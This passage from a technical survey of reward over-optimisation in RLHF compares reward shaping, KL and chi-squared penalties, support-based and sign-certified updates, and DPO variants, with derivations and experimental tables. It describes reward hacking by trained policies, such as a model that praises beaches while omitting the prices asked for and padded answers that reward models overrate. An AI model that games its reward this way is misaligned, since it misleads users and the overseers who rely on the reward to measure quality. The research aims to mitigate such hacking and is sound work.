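The transform also offers a way to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness score. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the transformed totals correspond to 0.81 and 0.45, and at λ = 1 the optimal policy favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This treats the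 product as the probability that a response is good in both respects, which assumes that the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, summing the transformed rewards produced more responses that beat the reference policy's median on both properties than the best weighted sum of raw scores did. It also did better with best-of-n, where the transform does matter because it can change which response has the highest total. The reference scores replace the weights in balancing the two properties. A lower reference score for harmlessness makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on helpfulness. Developers still have to choose the reference scores, and Wang and colleagues say their own choices were probably not optimal.

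### How much the shape of the reward matters

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) leave out the logarithm and use σ(r − r₀) as the reward, a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR). This reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a response beats one from the reference policy. It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. It is steepest where the two responses score the same, which is where training starts.

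They compared it with other methods by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass over the prompts. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, then judged the results against the starting model, with a correction for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| *ODIN* | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score | 47.6% |
| WARM | 60.7% |
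| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The policy collapsed when it was trained on the raw score. When a user asked a similarly trained model how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas, the model praised the beaches at length and gave no prices.

These figures exaggerate how much the methods differ in general. All the runs used a very light KL penalty, with λ = 0.005. At that weight, the log-sigmoid's limit of 2^(1/λ) is 2^200, which is too high to matter in practice. In a separate test, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the results with the raw score, and so did capping the reward. The table also compares the policies at the end of training, when the worst had long since over-optimised. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version of the policy from each run.

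Rescaling the score did nearly as well as PAR, although it does not make the reward level off. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL penalty by ten, so much of the benefit may have come from effectively increasing the penalty. The shape of the reward mattered more when training continued. During a second pass over the prompts, win rates fell with rescaled scores and with WARM, but stayed fairly steady with PAR.

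That stability gives developers more time to stop training. In these experiments the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so developers could use the plateau to decide when to stop, without a gold measure. The researchers also found that PAR's reward tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8. A reward of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. Training therefore continues to reward higher scores beyond the point where they are informative.

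Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on PPO's value function, which has difficulty predicting very large rewards, and poor predictions lead to erratic updates. Their theorem does little to support this explanation because its limit on the variance of the total reward is so loose. The limit is 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and it equals one million at their setting of γ = 0.999.

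With PPO, the raw score led to over-optimisation or collapse in three of four base models, and PAR prevented the collapse in all three. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value function. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR, while DPO reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% to 81%. Some of what PAR prevents in PPO is therefore probably a failure of the training algorithm, which can happen alongside reward hacking and lower the win rate in the same way.

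## Limiting how far the policy moves

Ensembles, corrected reward models and reward shaping all change the score a response receives. Other remedies leave the score unchanged and limit how the policy can change, because a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike its training data. The standard limit is the KL penalty, which the newer methods try to replace or supplement.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

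A KL penalty depends only on a response's probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy. Doubling a response's probability adds 0.69λ to the penalty whether the response is excellent or worthless, so the penalty restrains improvements as well as errors.

In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 was bad but overrated, a policy that always gave the good response would earn a gold reward of 1, but no KL weight produces a gold reward above 0.18. Any weight large enough to keep the overrated response rare also keeps the good one from becoming common. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like early stopping.

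Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated exactly how much reward the optimal policy gains by moving. By the closed-form solution, log(π*/π_ref) equals r/λ minus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this under π*, averaging it again under π_ref and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\lambda\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

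The formula holds for any reward, even a very inaccurate one. Fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy are usually enough to estimate the gain, so a developer can find out before training how much the proxy reward could rise within a given KL budget. Estimating the gain in gold reward also requires gold scores for those responses.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error greater than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

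Suppose the reward model's error is independent of quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives responses with errors above t with probability 1/√t. The table compares this heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed one, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | Heavy tail: gain in proxy reward | Heavy tail: KL in nats | Light tail: gain in proxy reward | Light tail: KL in nats |
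|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The KL divergence is roughly the share of responses affected multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more common they have become. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows very slowly as t rises, while the errors grow in proportion to t. The policy can therefore gain more and more proxy reward with less and less KL divergence. With the light tail, the KL divergence grows along with the proxy reward.

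Kwa and colleagues prove that, with any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy can reach any target reward, however high, within any KL limit above zero. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the KL weight. When the KL divergence is very small, a light-tailed gold reward can barely rise. A bounded gold reward cannot fall far either, because the policy behaves almost exactly as before. The "catastrophe" is that optimisation can raise the proxy reward enormously while barely improving the gold reward.

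Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality have the opposite effect. The weight exp(r̃/λ) in the closed-form solution is the product of exp(r*/λ) and exp(δ/λ). If both factors have finite averages, the second cancels out of the expected gold reward. The policy therefore earns the same gold reward as one trained on the gold reward with the same λ, although it moves further from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, gold reward also grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

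Independence is essential to that result. The paper gives an example where quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right about every response more than one standard deviation from average. On the remaining, middling responses, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with large errors. However strictly a developer selects by score, average quality approaches 1 instead of continuing to rise. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the better middling responses need smaller errors to reach a high score, so they come to dominate.)

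### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They could not calculate the models' errors without a gold reward, so they examined the scores, which would normally have a heavy tail if the errors did. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail.

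Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the chat model had only about an e^(−1340) probability of writing it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 in reward. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

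The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out worse errors. But heavy tails probably do not explain why gold reward falls in experiments with reward models like these. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that errors and quality are related, so that the features a policy exploits also make its responses worse.

Over-optimisation does not require heavy-tailed errors. In the three-response example, the errors are bounded, but gold reward still collapses as λ falls.

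The theorem matters more for rewards that don't come from a reward model, such as financial returns, which have heavy tails. A bounded reward, such as the sigmoid that Fu and colleagues use, removes the problem. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding a stock-trading agent's reward would make it insensitive to very large gains and losses.

### A definition based on correlation

Skalse and colleagues' definition makes practically every reward model hackable, because it treats all policies alike. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead bases its definition on the responses that the reference policy gives. It calls a reward a proxy if its correlation ρ with the gold reward is positive across those responses. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less gold reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a policy whose gold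 reward has peaked and begun to fall, but is still higher than the reference policy's, has over-optimised without hacking the reward.

The correlation also gives a lower bound on the change in gold reward:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]}{\sigma_{r^*}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde r]}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

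Here σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, minus 1.

The bound can be derived by measuring both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Under the reference policy this remainder is uncorrelated with the gold reward, but a new policy can favour responses where it is large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this effect, because it implies that no policy can change the average of any quantity by more than that quantity's standard deviation times √χ².

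Since the proxy and the divergence are the only parts of the bound that depend on the policy, maximising the bound means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

A proxy that correlates more strongly with the gold reward therefore needs a lighter penalty.

### The same KL, a different chi-squared

Two hypothetical policies show how the divergences differ. One gives a common kind of answer 70% of the time instead of 50%, and the other gives a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time.

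| Change from the reference policy | KL in nats | χ² | Rise in proxy needed to guarantee improvement, if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer, from 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.16 | 0.24 standard deviations |
| Rare answer, from 0.0001% to 1% | 0.082 | 100 | 6 standard deviations |

KL divergence treats the two changes as equal because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. In the heavy-tail example, √χ² is about t while the gain in proxy reward is about 1.5√t, so the penalty outgrows the gain. More generally, bounding χ² limits the gain in any reward with finite variance.

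In the three-response example, ρ is 0.86 and the formula gives λ = 0.15. The optimal policy with this chi-squared penalty gives the good response 94.5% of the time and the overrated one 5.5%, for a gold reward of 0.83. The highest gold reward with a KL penalty is 0.18. But with a chi-squared weight below about 0.06, the policy gives only the overrated response.

This example favours the chi-squared penalty because the good response is fairly common and the overrated one is rare. If their probabilities were swapped, the penalty would hold back the good response instead. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the bound sometimes cannot rise above zero even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. A developer without a gold reward does not know ρ, and so cannot apply the formula for λ directly.

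### Chi-squared in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in four simulated control tasks and in RLHF. In a traffic simulation, the gold reward favoured short journey times and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, a car controlled by the policy stopped on a motorway slip road and blocked everyone behind it, so traffic already on the motorway kept moving fast.

In tasks like this, a small change in one action can lead to very different situations later. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step may stay close to the reference policy in its actions while the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore also applied the penalties to the policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that it reaches over time. For a language model that writes a single response, this is equivalent to penalising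 differences in actions.

The table shows the median gold reward over five random seeds, using the best weight for each penalty.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
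| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalising states as well as actions, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In a simulated pandemic, a KL penalty on states gave the best result. The evidence for chi-squared is therefore weaker than the evidence for occupancy measures, though occupancy measures make no difference in ordinary RLHF.

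The RLHF experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Chi-squared's main advantage over KL was reliability. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine weights tested, while KL did so at only two. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the chi-squared policies won 52% to 54% of comparisons with the reference policy in all five runs, so training improved the policy only slightly. The KL policies had a similar median, 51.5%, but one run fell to 12%.

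The best weight, 0.0008, was also far from the theoretical one. The range of weights tested implies a σ of about 0.8 for the proxy, so a correlation of 0.8 would call for λ = 0.48. At weights of 0.25 and 0.8, the policies finished slightly below the reference. The experiment added χ² to PPO's loss without the square root, so the weights are not directly comparable. The RLHF result therefore supports strong penalties on rare responses in general, but does not test the bound itself.

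A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the policy against the worst-case reward among those with a given correlation with the proxy, instead of against one fixed proxy. It reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in several environments.

### Staying within the reward model's data

The reference policy is only an indirect guide to where a reward model is reliable. The reward model may have been trained on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and a KL penalty discourages those too. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), a method from Dai and colleagues, therefore estimates which responses the preference data supports.

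Their reward model, like Yang and colleagues', keeps the language model's original output layer, which learns to predict the next token of the responses in the preference data. A token counts as unsupported if this layer gives it a probability below 0.0001.

BSPO then changes PPO's value function so that the expected score after an unsupported token is −15, below any real score. Suppose the value function predicts a score of 2 halfway through a response, and the policy picks an unsupported token. The expected score drops by 17, so PPO makes that token less likely, even if the reward model would have rated the finished response highly. BSPO does not change the values of supported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

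To test whether support predicts reliability, they collected responses from three ordinary PPO runs and paired each with one from the initial policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses, but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common during training. This is some of the more direct evidence that distribution shift makes reward models less accurate in RLHF. Length may explain some of the gap, however, because a longer response has more chances to include an unsupported token.

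### How BSPO compares

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO, a KL penalty, Moskovitz and colleagues' constraint and two ensembles of four reward models, one using the minimum score and the other a variance penalty. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxy sizes, and that reward kept rising throughout training, while most of the other methods over-optimised. BSPO also did not over-optimise at KL divergences where policies with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse, which supports the idea that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of risk.

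The researchers also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the original preference labels and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial one.

| | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test did not include the KL penalty or the constraint. BSPO was fairly insensitive to the threshold for unsupported tokens between 0.0001 and 0.000001, but improved more slowly with thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0000001.

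Checking one token at a time can miss responses that are unusual as a whole. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, a language model usually assigns further repetition a high probability, so each repeated token could count as supported. The method also cannot detect errors that come from the preference data, such as a bias towards long answers.

### Which updates would survive a change in the reward model?

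Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict individual updates instead of the policy's overall movement. They use a variant of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the average for the group of responses to the same prompt. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one.

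The method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign. If h_j is the list of features that this layer receives for response j, and h̄ is the group's average, the smallest such change has size

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of change to guard against. Suppose two responses both score one point above the average, and their features lie 0.5 and 4 away from the group's average, so their values of Δ are 2 and 0.25. With ε = 0.5, the first keeps 75% of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its above-average score.

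Ono and colleagues compared the method with BSPO and with AdvPO, Zhang and colleagues' method for estimating uncertainty from one reward model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the larger ones.

| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO variant alone | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
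|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

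SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though its lead was small in some. BSPO did much worse than in its original tests. It was clearly the best method in one setting, but on summaries it did worse than the uncorrected method with both larger policies, and on AlpacaFarm it finished below the starting model. The BSPO results in the last four rows come from single runs, so they are less certain.

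SignCert-PO still needed a strong enough KL penalty. With a KL weight of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO. With weights of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the GRPO variant alone. At 0.01, its final gold reward was also higher than that variant's peak, so it did better than perfect early stopping would have. The benefit was largest when the reward model was trained on little preference data, and shrank with more data.

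Δ_j measures how easily a ranking would change, not whether the ranking is right. Because the score is a weighted sum of the features, Δ_j depends only on the direction in which a response differs from the group. If the response differs mainly in features that the reward model wrongly rewards, Δ_j is large and training relies on the score.

### Distance, rarity and absence from the data

The methods differ in what they treat as unsafe, and so in which errors they leave alone:

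| Method | What it treats as unsafe | An overrated response it can still allow |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from the reference policy | A rare one whose error is large compared with λ |
| Chi-squared penalty | Responses that are rare under the reference policy | A common one |
| BSPO | Tokens that are very unlikely in the preference data | One made up of likely tokens |
| SignCert-PO | Scores whose advantage could easily change sign | One that the reward model overrates consistently |

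The padded answer about boiling an egg would pass most of these checks. The reference policy already gives it 10% of the time, so raising its share to 90% produces a χ² of about 7, whereas raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1% produces 100. The padded answer's tokens are also ordinary. If the reward model has learned to favour length, a small change to its last layer may not reverse the ranking. Limits on how far the policy moves work best against errors on unfamiliar responses, but this error comes from the preference data.

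The methods also hold back different improvements. A chi-squared penalty discourages an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never gives, even if the preference data contains many like it. BSPO would allow that answer, but it penalises an equally good one that uses tokens missing from the data. Dai and colleagues note that this is a problem when the training prompts differ from those in the preference data, because a prompt may then have no supported response.

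## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where policies improve and then get worse even though there is no separate reward model and the policy generates no responses during training. DPO still fits a reward function to the preference data, but that function is part of the policy.

### The reward inside the policy

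DPO starts from the closed-form solution, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

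The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with λ log(π/π_ref) as the score, which researchers call the implicit reward. Every policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward. DPO therefore fits a proxy and fully optimises the policy against it in the same step.

The smaller λ is, the more the policy has to change to express a given preference. To express a 90% preference between two answers that start out equally likely, it has to make one 9 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, but 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times as likely at λ = 0.1. If the data contain only one label for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever the value of λ. A variant called IPO therefore replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between this gap and a fixed target.

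### What the preference pairs leave open

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose gold rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. The table compares the reference policy with three others at λ = 0.5.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
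| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Moves from B to A | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Moves from A and B to C | 27% | 3% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Moves further to C | 8.1% | 0.1% | 91.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The loss depends only on how much more likely A is than B. The two middle policies both make A nine times as likely as B, so their losses are equal, although one is much better than the reference and the other much worse. The last policy has the lowest loss, even though the probability of A, the preferred answer, has fallen from 45% to 8%. Its implicit reward is about two points higher for C than for A, although C was not in any comparison.

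A separate reward model's score for C would also be a guess. But in reinforcement learning the policy's own responses determine the KL penalty, so shifting probability towards C lowers the objective unless the reward model overrates C, whereas the DPO loss contains no term for C.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this problem is general. Possible responses vastly outnumber comparisons, so many policies can reach the same minimum loss, including some that mostly give responses absent from the data. They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with three demonstrations and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences that were in neither the demonstrations nor the preference pair. Repeated DPO runs distributed that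 probability differently, as expected if the data do not determine where it goes.

### The rise and fall in quality

In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of λ. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

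With all three methods, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most 6.9-billion-parameter policies with a small λ performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence grew. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so repeated passes over the data cannot be the cause. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Bai and colleagues' dialogue data showed a similar pattern.

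The smallest models moved furthest from the reference policy, and their performance declined almost immediately. With IPO, the largest models showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that the policy's size hardly mattered, but that larger reward models gave higher peak performance. In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so the two results are compatible.

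Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with win rates in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, the form of their best-of-n law, a quadratic in d (the square root of the divergence), fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data support a rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to tell which law it follows.

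Training statistics did not show when to stop training. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too.

A drop in the probability of the preferred answers does not by itself indicate over-optimisation either. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on those answers before running DPO, so the answers resemble samples from it. For such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −D_KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy changes. Some decline is therefore normal. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only when the probability dropped further.

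### Adding a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues' remedy trains the policy against a reward function chosen to be unfavourable to it while still fitting the preference data:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_b)-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here y comes from the policy and y_b from a baseline, for which the researchers use the dataset's preferred answers. L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. In the three-answer example, lowering C's score does not increase L(r), because no comparison includes C. A policy that favours C is therefore likely to receive a low reward.

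A few steps turn this contest into an ordinary loss. If swapping the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, one can solve for the policy first. For a fixed r, the closed-form solution gives the best policy, whose penalised reward is λ log Z(x). That leaves

$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\log Z(x)-r(x,y_b)\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Writing r in terms of its optimal policy cancels log Z(x) and turns L(r) into the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the result is

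$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_b\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

The extra term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers. It rewards the policy for reproducing these answers, whereas the demonstration-guided training described earlier rewards it for matching their score. In the example, the term breaks the tie between the two middle policies, and the combined loss is lowest for a policy that always gives A.

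Liu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's gold reward falls short of any competing policy's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. This holds if the true reward is among the candidate reward functions and the data cover the competing policy, meaning that a reward function with small errors on the dataset's pairs cannot have large errors on that policy's answers. This is called partial coverage because the data need not cover every other policy.

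The bound is far too loose to use as a margin of safety. It contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 5 and the coverage and complexity factors set to 1, guaranteeing a shortfall below one point would take roughly 750 million pairs. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires the set of reward functions to meet a convexity-like condition, which neural networks do not generally satisfy.

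The researchers tested the combined loss on two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma:

| | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: with supervised loss | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other method, judged by GPT-4 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

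Every difference favours the supervised loss, but most are small. The direct comparisons used only 150 prompts per model, so their standard error is about four percentage points. The preferred answers also kept a higher probability during training when the loss was added, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence of less over-optimisation. But the loss directly raises those probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues found that they can fall while the model improves. Plotting judged quality against KL divergence would have been a better test.

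### Changing one function in DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change the penalty itself. If z is the ratio π/π_ref for a response, DPO's implicit reward is λ log z. Their method, χPO, uses

$$\lambda\,(z+\log z)$$

The rest of the loss is the same as DPO's, except that χPO also caps the difference between the two scores. The new function comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and repeating DPO's derivation. The KL penalty is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, in which case the derivation fails.

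The extra z matters most for responses that become much more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) under a KL penalty, but only by up to around 11 under the mixed penalty.

Huang and colleagues show what this changes in an example with four answers. With 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives a decent answer 50% of the time, a worthless one 49%, and two rare answers 0.5% each. The decent answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, but the learner does not know which is which. There is about a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. At λ = 0.1, the results are:

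| | Decent answer | Overrated rare answer | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO makes every answer in the dataset less likely, including the decent one. A larger λ helps, but no value raises DPO's gold reward above about 0.42. Adding the supervised loss does not help, because each answer in the data has the same probability under both candidate policies. Huang and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that Liu and colleagues' guarantee can fail without convexity. The supervised loss may still help in practice, where training chooses among far more than two policies.

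χPO protects against a bad guess; it does not improve the average here. If training were equally likely to settle on either reward function, DPO would average 0.50 and χPO 0.48. The protection is worth more if most unfamiliar responses are bad, as is probably true of text.

### Why chi-squared needs less coverage

The guarantee for χPO relies on a coverage coefficient, C, which is the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, or 1 + χ². Suppose the fitted reward has a typical error of ε on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most about ε√C. Ignoring constants, the chi-squared penalty subtracts λC, and

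$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\lambda C\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\lambda}$$

for every value of C. However far the policy moves, the reward it gains from errors can exceed the penalty only by this fixed amount. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because C can be enormous while the KL divergence is small.

As a result, the data only have to cover the competitor, and the set of reward functions need not be convex. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The best λ for χPO still depends on the competitor's unknown coverage, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose λ from data.

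The theorem also assumes a limit on the implicit reward gap between any two responses, but in practice χPO caps the gap only for pairs in the dataset. In the earlier three-answer example, χPO's loss is lower for the policy that moves probability from B to A (0.14) than for the one that moves it to C (0.23), whereas DPO's loss did not distinguish them. But χPO's loss is lowest for the policy that gives C 92% of the time, which the theorem's assumption would exclude but the cap does not.

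Huang and colleagues tested χPO on one language model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia that summarised Reddit posts. The table shows the win rate against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| λ | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
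| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting, λ = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO performed almost equally. χPO degraded much less with a small λ and long training, though its performance also declined after four passes at λ = 0.05. At the same λ, χPO applies a stronger penalty, and it kept the policy much closer to the reference. The experiment did not include DPO with a larger λ, so some of χPO's advantage may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

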